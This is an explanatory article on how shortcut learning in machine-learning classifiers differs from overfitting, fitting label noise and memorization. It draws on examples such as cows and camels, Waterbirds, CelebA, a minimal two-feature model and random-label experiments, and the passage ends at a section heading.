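# How shortcut learning differs from overfitting, fitting label noise and memorization

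## What a model can fit in its training data, and how it is tested

A machine-learning model overfits when it learns patterns that occur only by chance in its training sample. It fits label noise when it learns to reproduce wrong labels, and it memorizes a training example when it gets that example right only because the example was in the training data. In shortcut learning, the model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in data from the same source as the training set, such as grass in photographs of cows, but not elsewhere. A model can score perfectly on its training data in any of these four cases, so telling them apart requires other tests.

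### Training and the random split

Most of the models at issue here are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and returns a label, say "cow". Developers build one by collecting inputs with known labels and adjusting the model until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. The ordinary form of this procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM): out of all the rules the model could express, pick one with the lowest average error on the training examples. For a rule h and n training examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y,

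training error of h = (number of training examples with h(x) ≠ y) / n

Neural networks minimize a smoother penalty in place of this raw count of mistakes, but the idea is the same.

Developers want a model to have low error on new inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give the usual formal definition of this error in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They assume that some unknown distribution produces the pairs of inputs and labels, and define the true error of h as the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a fresh pair. Low training error does not guarantee low true error because, for any dataset, many rules fit it perfectly but give different labels to other inputs. A large neural network can express many of these rules. Researchers call a model overparameterized when it is large enough to fit every training example, including those with wrong labels, and they call such a fit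 interpolation.

Nobody can compute the true error because nobody knows the distribution. Developers estimate it by splitting their data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other, the held-out data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Developers often set aside a third part, the validation set, for choosing among candidate models. After a random split, the held-out and training examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is a separate draw from the same distribution. The generalization gap is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on i.i.d. held-out data.

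The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning uses two students to explain the purpose of the split. Ellie prepares for an exam by memorizing the answers to previous years' questions, while Irene looks for patterns and gets 90% right. If the exam reuses old questions, Ellie scores 100%. If the questions are new, Irene may well still get 90%, but Ellie's memorized answers won't help her.

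The split has a limit, though. It makes the two parts of one collection alike, and does nothing about inputs from outside that collection. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the case of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling threw away the information about which patterns stay stable from one writer to the next. And no one shuffles the inputs that a model meets once it is in use. To find out how a model copes with a change, developers need shifted test data, meaning examples from a distribution in which some relation between input and label differs from training. (The literature also calls these out-of-distribution data.)

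### Cows and camels

Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment about cows and camels. In a version with numbers added, the training set has 1,000 photographs, half of each animal. In 900 of them, the animal stands on its usual background, which is grass for cows and sand for camels. The other 100 show 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass.

There are two sets of new photographs. The first is i.i.d. held-out data from the same source, so 90% of the animals again appear on their usual backgrounds. The second consists of the same photographs with every background swapped, so only 10% of the animals appear on their usual backgrounds.

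Three rules could label photographs of cows and camels. A lookup table stores each training photograph with its label and picks one of the two labels at random for any other photograph. The background rule labels a photograph "cow" if the background is grass and "camel" if it is sand. The shape rule uses the animal's outline, which we assume is always enough to tell a cow from a camel.

| Rule | Training data | I.i.d. held-out data | Backgrounds swapped |
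| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Background | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lookup table's failure shows up on held-out data as a generalization gap of 50 points. Swapping the backgrounds doesn't change its held-out accuracy, because it guesses at random on new images and is right half the time whatever the background. The background rule scores 90% on both the training and held-out sets, so it has no gap. A developer with no better rule to compare it with would have no reason to worry until the backgrounds changed.

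In general, the background rule's accuracy equals the share of test photographs that show the usual background. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) calls this share ρ. In its simulated version of the problem, ρ is 0.9 in training and 0.5 at test time, when the background rule would do no better than chance. The swap above is harsher, with ρ = 0.1.

If these three rules were the only candidates, ERM would not choose the background rule, because the shape rule has lower training error. But a large model can combine rules. It can use the background for the 900 ordinary photographs and store the 100 exceptions one by one, using example-specific features. These are details, such as the exact noise pattern of a single image, that identify that image and carry no information about others. The combined rule scores 100% in training, 90% on held-out data and 10% after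 the swap. Its training error is the same as the shape rule's. Bayat and colleagues found that ERM ended up with a solution of this sort in their simulation when the inputs contained example-specific noise.

### Wrong labels

Suppose next that someone flips 5% of the labels at random in both the training and held-out photographs, so that fifty training photographs have the wrong label. The shape rule falls to 95% on the training labels, although there is nothing wrong with the rule. To get back to 100%, a model has to fit the label noise, which means giving the wrong answer on exactly those fifty photographs. Because they were picked at random, they share no feature that sets them apart from the others, so the model can only use features specific to each photograph.

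The harm from fitting wrong labels depends on how the rule labels new photographs. Two rules can both fit all fifty wrong labels. One uses shape and keeps a list of fifty exceptions that apply only to those exact images. The other gives each photograph the label of the training photograph with the most similar animal. Even if the closest match is always an animal of the same kind, this second rule gives one new photograph in twenty a wrong label, because its match was mislabeled.

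| Rule | Training data, labels as given | Held-out data, labels as given | Held-out data, correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Shape with fifty exceptions | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Copying the closest match | 100% | 90.5% | 95% |

(The 90.5% is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05. The copied label agrees with the given one when both are right or both are wrong.)

So two models can fit the same noise equally well, while only one of them predicts worse on new data because of it. Deep networks often fit their training data perfectly and still generalize well, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. This goes against the older statistical intuition that a perfect fit is a sign of overfitting.

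Flipping labels by chance is the simplest kind of label noise, and real errors mostly look different. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, distinguish three models of it:

- In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the others. The 5% flips above are of this kind.
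- In class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true class.
- In instance-dependent noise, it depends on the individual input as well.

Their example of an input likely to be mislabeled is a photograph of a dog with the contrast lowered until the fur and snout disappear, leaving a silhouette that could pass for a black cat. Among the camel photographs, those that don't show the hump might be at risk. From here on, noise is random if the errors are independent of the input, and systematic if they depend on some property of it.

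Wrong labels also turn up in the test sets used to compare models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets, then had five people check each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average. The rate ranges from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, and is about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found that most of this noise is systematic.

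### What the four terms mean

Overfitting is fitting accidents of the training sample, so that error on i.i.d. held-out data is higher than it would be with another available rule. A generalization gap alone is not overfitting. The shape rule with fifty exceptions has a gap of 5 points on the labels as given, but no rule in the table does better on held-out data. Dive into Deep Learning makes the same point about real networks, the best of which often do far better on training data than on held-out data. The copying rule does overfit, because the plain shape rule does better on held-out data.

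A model has memorized a single training photograph if it classifies the photograph correctly when trained on it, but incorrectly when trained again without it. Researchers have turned this comparison into a numerical score. Memorized examples can have correct labels. For example, a model that classifies photographs by their background and stores the exceptions has memorized 50 correctly labelled photographs of cows on sand.

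The core feature is the property that the designers intend the model to use, here the animal's shape, and its relation to the label is meant to hold everywhere. A shortcut feature, here the background, predicts the label in the training distribution but not under the conditions that matter. Shortcut learning is relying on a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

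Many papers call such features "spurious", which can mislead, because the correlation need not be a coincidence. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the moon, but the link is stable and could be useful. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how the data was collected. Cows do spend their time on grass, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class is a product of collection. The same survey notes that which features count as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the animal would be spurious.

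Overfitting, label noise and memorization are all defined by the training sample or its labels, whereas shortcut learning is defined by a change of conditions. To call the background rule a shortcut, one must specify where else the model has to work. Geirhos and colleagues include this difference in a nested classification of rules, ordered by the tests they pass.

### Groups, Waterbirds and CelebA

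Researchers can sometimes find a shortcut without new data. If they record the background of each photograph, they can split the held-out data into four groups: cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. The shortcut feature, the background, agrees with the label in the first two groups (the majority groups) and disagrees with it in the last two (the minority groups). The background rule gets 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups, but this difference is not visible in its average of 90%.

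Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. If a distribution shift changes only how common each group is, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. To measure it, someone must first identify the background as relevant and label it.

Waterbirds is one of two image datasets used often in this research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water (ocean or lake) and 95% of landbirds on land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. To measure accuracy on the rare groups, they split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set.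 When reporting average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training set, so the average approximates accuracy on an i.i.d. test set.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut feature is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. These are ordinary photographs, unlike the pasted birds in Waterbirds, so the groups can differ in more than hair and gender. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) mention in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that one group in a real dataset may have noisier labels than another. Waterbirds has label errors too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests on both datasets and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected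 labels.

When Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM, it fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group of both datasets. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. The CelebA figure is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers. The exact numbers vary with the training set-up. Bayat and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for ERM of 66.4% and 72.6% on Waterbirds, and of 47.2% and 54.3% on CelebA, depending on whether the validation data came with group labels. In both papers, the networks got the exceptions right in training but failed on many new examples of the same kind, whereas the background rule in the table of cows and camels got its exceptions wrong in training as well.

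## The view that shortcut learning and overfitting are separate failures

In the table of cows and camels, the lookup table lost 50 points between training and held-out data, while the background rule lost nothing until the backgrounds changed. Some researchers conclude that overfitting and shortcut learning are different kinds of failure. In their view, an overfitted model has learned a pattern that doesn't hold in the source of its data, while a shortcut is a pattern that does hold there but fails when the model is used elsewhere. If they are right, the two failures have different causes and need different remedies.

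### A nested classification of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a model could learn by the tests that each rule passes. Their example is a toy task, telling a white star from a white moon. In the training images, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the other two quarters. The classification has four levels, each inside the one before:

1. All rules, including useless ones. An example is to answer "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel, which every image does.
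2. Rules that fit the training images. A rule that gets no further than this, such as a lookup table, fails on new images from the same source. It uses what Geirhos and colleagues call overfitting features.
3. Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. This task has at least three: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars).
4. The intended rule, here shape, which also passes tests on shifted data.

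A shortcut is a rule that reaches level 3 but not level 4, so by definition no rule can be both an overfitting solution and a shortcut. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks end up with shortcuts.

Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on 4,000 generated images, half showing each shape. In the fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. The convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image and averages the results, which discards most of the information about where the shape was. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On 2,000 new images in which the shapes could appear anywhere, the convolutional network again scored 100%, but the fully connected network scored 51.0%, about what guessing would give.

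The fully connected network must have relied on location rather than the number of white pixels, because that number does not change when the shape moves. Such a network can easily compute a location rule with one weighted sum of the pixels, using positive weights in the two star quarters and negative weights in the other two. The convolutional network's score of 100% is harder to interpret, because it may have learned shape or counted white pixels. Only a test with shapes of varying size would distinguish the two.

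Both networks fitted the same data perfectly, so the data can't explain why they differed. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by three of the same researchers, argues that location and shape are both valid solutions given the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. Location correlates perfectly with the label here. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because that depends on its relevance to the task, not its strength.

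Outside toy tasks, rules often pass a test only in part. The model that used the background and stored the exceptions lost accuracy twice, a little on held-out data and much more after the swap. On the view that the failures are separate, this model simply has both of them. The stored exceptions account for the first drop and the background for the second. (Bayat and colleagues argue that the stored exceptions are also what makes the background harmful.)

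### Accidents of a sample and regularities of its source

The main argument for the view concerns what happens when someone draws a fresh sample. Suppose that each photograph has 1,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to the animal, such as whether the file size is an even number. Each feature agrees with the label on about half of all photographs, but in a sample of 100, the best of the 1,000 will typically agree on about 66 by luck. A model that relies on this feature has overfitted. It will be right only half the time on new photographs, so a held-out set exposes the mistake. A larger training set makes the mistake less likely, because luck averages out. With 10,000 photographs, the best irrelevant feature agrees with the label on only about 52% of them.

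The background, by contrast, agrees with the label on 90% of photographs from this source, so it will agree on about 90% of any large sample from the source, whether the developer uses that sample for training or testing.

Geirhos and colleagues give an example from animal research in which rats found their way through a maze by the smell of the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have very limited colour vision. More runs in the same maze would never have revealed the mistake, since each colour always came with its own smell. The researchers discovered it by controlling for smell, which amounts to a test on shifted data.

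For a developer, this means that overfitting comes with a warning sign that shortcut learning lacks. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes high training accuracy with low validation accuracy as the classic sign of overfitting, and notes that no such straightforward indicator exists under distribution shift. Instead, it compares the internal representations of models with similar validation accuracy, and treats representations confined to few dimensions as a sign that a model relies on a small set of features.

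### Li's two-feature model

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, makes the argument exact with a model small enough to work through by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees a core feature Z and a shortcut feature S, each also +1 or −1. Each feature sometimes differs from the label, and the two features' errors are independent.

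The number γ measures how well Z agrees with the label, and it is the same everywhere. The number ρ does the same for S, and it varies from one source of data to another, for instance from hospital to hospital. To get γ, score each example +1 if Z matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, and take the average. If Z matches with probability p, this average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Setting 2p − 1 = γ and solving for p gives the accuracy of the rule that always answers with Z. The same steps work for S:

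accuracy of the core rule = (1 + γ) / 2

accuracy of the shortcut rule = (1 + ρ) / 2

When ρ is 1, the shortcut always matches the label. At 0 it is no better than a coin flip, and at −1 it is always wrong. (Bayat and colleagues use ρ for something else, the share of examples on which the shortcut matches. Their 0.9 corresponds to 0.8 here.)

Li sets γ to 0.55 and ρ to 0.80 in the training data, then considers two other sources, one where the shortcut is slightly weaker and one where it tends to point the wrong way.

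| Rule | Same source as training (ρ = 0.80) | Weaker shortcut (ρ = 0.70) | Reversed shortcut (ρ = −0.30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Shortcut | 90% | 85% | 35% |

On i.i.d. data, the shortcut rule wins by 12.5 points. These are accuracies in the whole source, so luck in the draw of a sample plays no part in them. Combining the two features would not help either. When they disagree, the shortcut is right 72% of the time in the training source, so the best rule that uses both is to follow the shortcut every time. Li proves that logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, arrives at this rule whenever ρ in training is above γ. (The proof assumes some penalty on large weights, of any strength.)

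The shortcut rule therefore doesn't meet the definition of overfitting, because no other available rule does better on i.i.d. held-out data.

Li also shows how the choice of rule depends on the amount of data. Take a learner that tries both rules on n training examples and keeps the one with fewer mistakes. For each example, write 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and subtract the core rule's number from the shortcut rule's. The result is −1, 0 or 1. Its average over the whole source is −Δ/2, where Δ = ρ − γ. The learner chooses the shortcut if the average over its own sample is below zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, then gives

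probability of choosing the shortcut ≥ 1 − exp(−nΔ²/8)

Here Δ is 0.25, so the probability is at least 54% with 100 examples and at least 99% with 600. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation gives about 81% with only 20 examples and 99% with 100. The next table shows the bound alongside the irrelevant features from earlier.

| Training examples | Agreement of the best of 1,000 irrelevant features with the label | Probability of choosing the shortcut |
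| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 66% | at least 54% |
| 600 | about 57% | at least 99% |
| 10,000 | about 52% | above 99.9% |

More data thus makes a model less likely to mistake an accident for a pattern, and more likely to settle on the shortcut.

The bound covers only a choice between two fixed rules. Li tested the full logistic classifier in simulations, with sample sizes from 20 to 600 and 1,400 repetitions of each. As the sample grew, the classifier did worse than guessing in the source with the reversed shortcut but continued to outperform the core rule in the source with the weaker shortcut. Li presents these runs as checks on the theorems, not as evidence about real datasets. Geirhos and colleagues report a similar pattern in real data, where opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by several orders of magnitude.

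### Attraction, adoption and failure

In Li's model, a trained model will not necessarily use a shortcut that correlates with the label in training, and it will not necessarily fail if it does.

The first case is a perfect core feature, with γ = 1. The classifier computes the score w_Z·Z + w_S·S, where w_Z and w_S are learned weights, and predicts the sign of the score. The logistic loss keeps falling as the score moves further in the correct direction, even after the prediction is correct. If w_S starts at zero, putting a little weight on the shortcut makes the classifier more confident where the shortcut matches the label and less confident where it doesn't. The average loss therefore falls if the shortcut matches more often than not. The slope of the loss at this point is −ρ·σ(−w_Z), where σ is the logistic function and is always positive. Training therefore increases w_S whenever ρ is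 positive, which Li calls attraction.

A classifier can be attracted to the shortcut without adopting it, where adopting it means that the classifier's answers follow S when the two features disagree. Li proves that with a perfect core feature and a weight penalty, w_S always stays smaller than w_Z. The classifier therefore follows the core feature in every disagreement and makes no mistakes in any source. The shortcut changes only how confident those correct answers are, raising confidence where it matches the label and lowering it where it doesn't. The classifier adopts the shortcut only if the core feature is noisy enough for ρ in training to exceed γ.

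Even an adopted shortcut reduces accuracy only in some settings. Compared with the core rule, the loss in accuracy is (γ − ρ)/2, where ρ is now the value where the model is used. This is a loss of 42.5 points at ρ = −0.30 and a gain of 7.5 points at ρ = 0.70. The same model's shortcut could therefore lower accuracy at one hospital and raise it at another.

A shortcut that works more often in training can make larger models less likely to adopt it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify the sum of a list of integers as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest integer was odd or even, and the experiments varied the share of training examples on which this gave the right answer. At a share of 50%, where the shortcut is useless, two-layer models with two attention heads never learned a rule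 that worked without the shortcut. At 90%, they learned one in 77% of runs. In single-layer models, a higher share instead kept them relying on the shortcut. The strength of the correlation was therefore not enough to predict which models in these experiments would adopt the shortcut.

### Why networks adopt a shortcut when the core feature is perfect

In Li's model, the classifier adopts the shortcut because the shortcut is the better predictor. That can't be the reason in Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label and the background matches it in only 95% of the training images. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) points out that networks still rely on the background, even though the best possible predictor for such training data ignores it and ordinary training is meant to find that predictor.

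In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two separately, they gave each example two hidden numbers, a core number and a shortcut number. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most that often. They then mixed both numbers into an input of 100 values, with the shortcut number at a larger scale to make it more available. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data and counted any reliance on the shortcut beyond that classifier's as shortcut bias.

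When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less predictive. In one such case, the shortcut matched the label 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature. Linear models showed little bias toward the more available feature, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced this bias, and deeper networks showed more of it. Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide two-layer network, using several approximations. In that analysis, the network's sensitivity to a feature depends on the feature's scale multiplied by the distance between the two classes along that feature. This distance grows with predictivity, so a large enough scale can make up for lower predictivity.

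In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as a feature. The network relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. They also trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time and the background matched it to varying degrees. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background indicated different labels fell steeply, and much further than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy on these images rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

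Availability explains a good deal, but two aspects of these experiments complicate the result. No core feature predicted the label perfectly, so a classifier could always gain something from the shortcut. The synthetic training sets also held only 3,200 examples, so some of the bias may have come from chance patterns in the sample. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) removes both complications.

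Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Someone who knows only one of these two numbers still has a 50% chance of guessing the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a small share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise. All labels are correct, so the XOR rule is always right.

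Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights after each small batch of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar use it to train a two-layer network, drawing a new batch from the source at every step. Because each batch is new to the network, like a held-out set, the network has no fixed sample whose chance patterns it could fit, and it gains nothing by memorizing exceptions.

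The network learns the shortcut anyway. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and to 0% on the minority group. This holds after as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR if the shortcut weren't there. The proof follows the weights through training:

- After a very short initial phase, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially, because the third number is informative without any help from the others.
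- The weights that detect XOR grow at a similar percentage rate, but they start with a push that is smaller by a factor of about √d.
- Before long, the network classifies the majority examples correctly and with confidence, so they contribute almost nothing to further learning. The minority examples still would, but they are too rare to make up for it, and growth towards XOR nearly stops.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the same loss of learning signal in ordinary training on a fixed dataset, where the model then overfits the few minority examples. With fresh batches, the network can't overfit this way. Its failure looks more like underfitting, because it has learned one simple cue and missed a pattern that would have given it a perfect score, including on i.i.d. data.

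This is good evidence that a network can learn a shortcut without overfitting at all, although the theorem covers an extreme case. It requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so that exceptions become ever rarer. For a constant share of exceptions there is no full proof. Simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar with d = 100 suggest that the network does learn XOR in the end if the share is large enough. Some of its units then specialize in XOR and others in the shortcut, and the shortcut units don't go away. In a simplified version with a single unit, the XOR feature grows at the rate

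2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and about 0.09 when 1% are, so learning takes more than four times as long with 1%. These results, like those on odd and even sums, are evidence against Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". In the simulations, the network learns the easy rule first, and with enough exceptions and training it also learns the other rule.

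### Overfitting to a distribution

Many researchers call shortcut learning a kind of overfitting. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, warns that complex models "have more capacity to overfit spurious correlations". It recommends regularization and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples). It illustrates the problem with an old story, probably a legend, about a model meant to recognize tanks for the US military. The pictures with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the model learned to classify the pictures by the sky.

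Part of the disagreement comes from the word "spurious". Statisticians use it for any correlation that isn't causal, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* gives the example of a link between the phase of the moon and air quality that came from sampling error and disappeared in a new sample. That example belongs with overfitting. The link between tides and the brightness of the night isn't causal either, but it would persist in new samples. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for correlations that tend to change when the distribution of real-world data shifts.

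One could extend the word "overfitting" to models that fit their distribution too closely. But in Li's model, the most overfitted rule would then be the one with the best possible accuracy on new data from the same source, and collecting more of that data would make the overfitting worse. The extended use also obscures a difference in remedies. A few dozen pictures from other days might have helped the tank model, while a thousand more from the same days would not have. Regularization is a standard remedy for overfitting, but whether it helps with shortcuts would have to be tested.

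The objection does better when the data come from several sources. Suppose that ρ is 0.80 in half of all hospitals and −0.30 in the other half, and that γ is 0.55 as before. The average ρ is 0.25. This is below γ, so a classifier trained on every hospital would use the core feature. A classifier trained on one hospital, chosen at random, has a 50% chance of adopting the shortcut. With two hospitals the chance is 25%, because both would need to have ρ = 0.80, and with ten it is about 5%. (This assumes equally many patients from each hospital, and enough of them for luck with individual patients not to matter.)

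A developer who trains on one or two hospitals has literally overfitted to a small sample of hospitals. Keeping one hospital out of the training data could expose the mistake, just as held-out photographs expose a lookup table. Whether the failure is overfitting or shortcut learning depends on whether one counts hospitals or patients as the examples. Adding patients from the same hospital makes the model more likely to learn the shortcut, while adding hospitals makes it less likely. A random split of the patients checks only for overfitting to patients. Sampling more widely does not always help, though. Cows stand on grass almost everywhere, so the correlation between cows and grass would change little with photographs from more farms.

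"Overfitting to a benchmark" can also mean trying many models on one test set and keeping the one that scores best. The developer then fits chance features of that test set, and a fresh test set from the same source would reveal this.

### Who decides which rule is intended

The other main objection is that the classification depends on someone's intentions. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". In practice, researchers have several different things in mind. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* reviewed 287 papers and sorted their reasons for objecting to a correlation. A paper could give more than one reason:

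| Reason for objecting to a correlation | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| It does not generalize to other data | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 18% |

Only 4% relied on a causal definition.

These reasons can conflict. The shortcut in Li's example generalizes well to a hospital where ρ is 0.70 and beats the core feature there. If it were a metal token on an X-ray, a doctor would still call it irrelevant to pneumonia. The same review points out that papers that appeal to generalization rarely specify which other data the model should generalize to. It can't be all other data, because every correlation fails to hold in some possible distribution.

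Formal definitions have not settled the matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed one. In its own scheme, one can define core features and noise features directly, but defining a shortcut requires a comparison between two features. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about predicting how well different algorithms will do on a given problem, avoids intentions altogether. It calls a feature spurious if it satisfies two conditions:

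- In training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks.
- In deployment, it carries no such information.

This definition fits Li's model when ρ is 0.80 in training and 0 in deployment, but it excludes some standard cases. A perfect core feature already contains all the information about the label, so the location of the stars and moons doesn't count as a spurious feature, and neither does the third number in the XOR task. A reversed shortcut doesn't count either, because at ρ = −0.30 it still carries information about the label, and someone who knew about the reversal could invert it to predict the label.

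Comparing error rates covers all these cases. This means specifying the data the model will be used on, then checking whether the rule it learned makes more errors on that data than another rule it could have learned from the same features. In Li's model, the difference in error rates is (γ − ρ)/2, as given earlier. This difference can be measured, and people can agree on it even if they disagree about which features the model should use.

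The objection is correct that someone must still say where the model will be used, but this requirement is itself a difference between the two failures. A developer can test for overfitting just by splitting the data at random. No such test exists for shortcuts when all the data come from one source, because a training set with ρ = 0.80 looks the same whether ρ in the next hospital is 0.70 or −0.30.

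## How memorization differs from fitting noise, and when it helps

Some researchers argue that memorization can help a model learn. A lookup table gets every training photograph right and can only guess at new ones, but a model that has memorized a correctly labelled photograph may do better on similar photographs later. If the training set contains only one photograph of its kind, memorizing it may be the only way to learn anything about that kind. On this view, memorization does harm only when the stored label is wrong and affects the model's other answers.

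### Networks that fit random labels

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet a random label, then trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. Random labels contain no pattern that could help with new images, so a network can only fit them by memorizing.

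| Dataset and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On new images, the networks trained on random labels necessarily did no better than guessing. But they fitted the training set surprisingly easily, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks even fitted CIFAR-10 labels attached to images of random pixels. When the researchers randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

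These results undercut the usual explanations of why trained models generalize. One was that a family of models can fit only a limited number of labelings, so a good fit is unlikely to be luck. Rademacher complexity makes this precise. Each training example gets a random label of +1 or −1, and the complexity is the agreement between these labels and the best-matching rule in the family, averaged over many draws. A value near 0 means that the family can't fit random labels, and a value of 1 means that it can fit any labels. The theory guarantees a small generalization gap when this number is small. For the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, it appears to be close to 1, in which case the theory gives no useful guarantee.

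Another explanation was uniform stability, which measures how much replacing a single example can change a training method's output. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for both CIFAR-10 rows of the table and can't explain why the gap is 14 points in one and 90 in the other.

The third candidate was regularization, meaning changes to training that favour simpler solutions. It helped, but the networks also generalized without it. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on large weights combined with randomly cropped copies of the images raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the full set of regularizers raised accuracy by 18 points, but the network still scored 59.80% without them, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

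The older theory was not false, though. The review *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* notes that one family of its bounds covers the worst case over all data distributions. Such a bound can hold and still be useless for a particular network trained on real photographs.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

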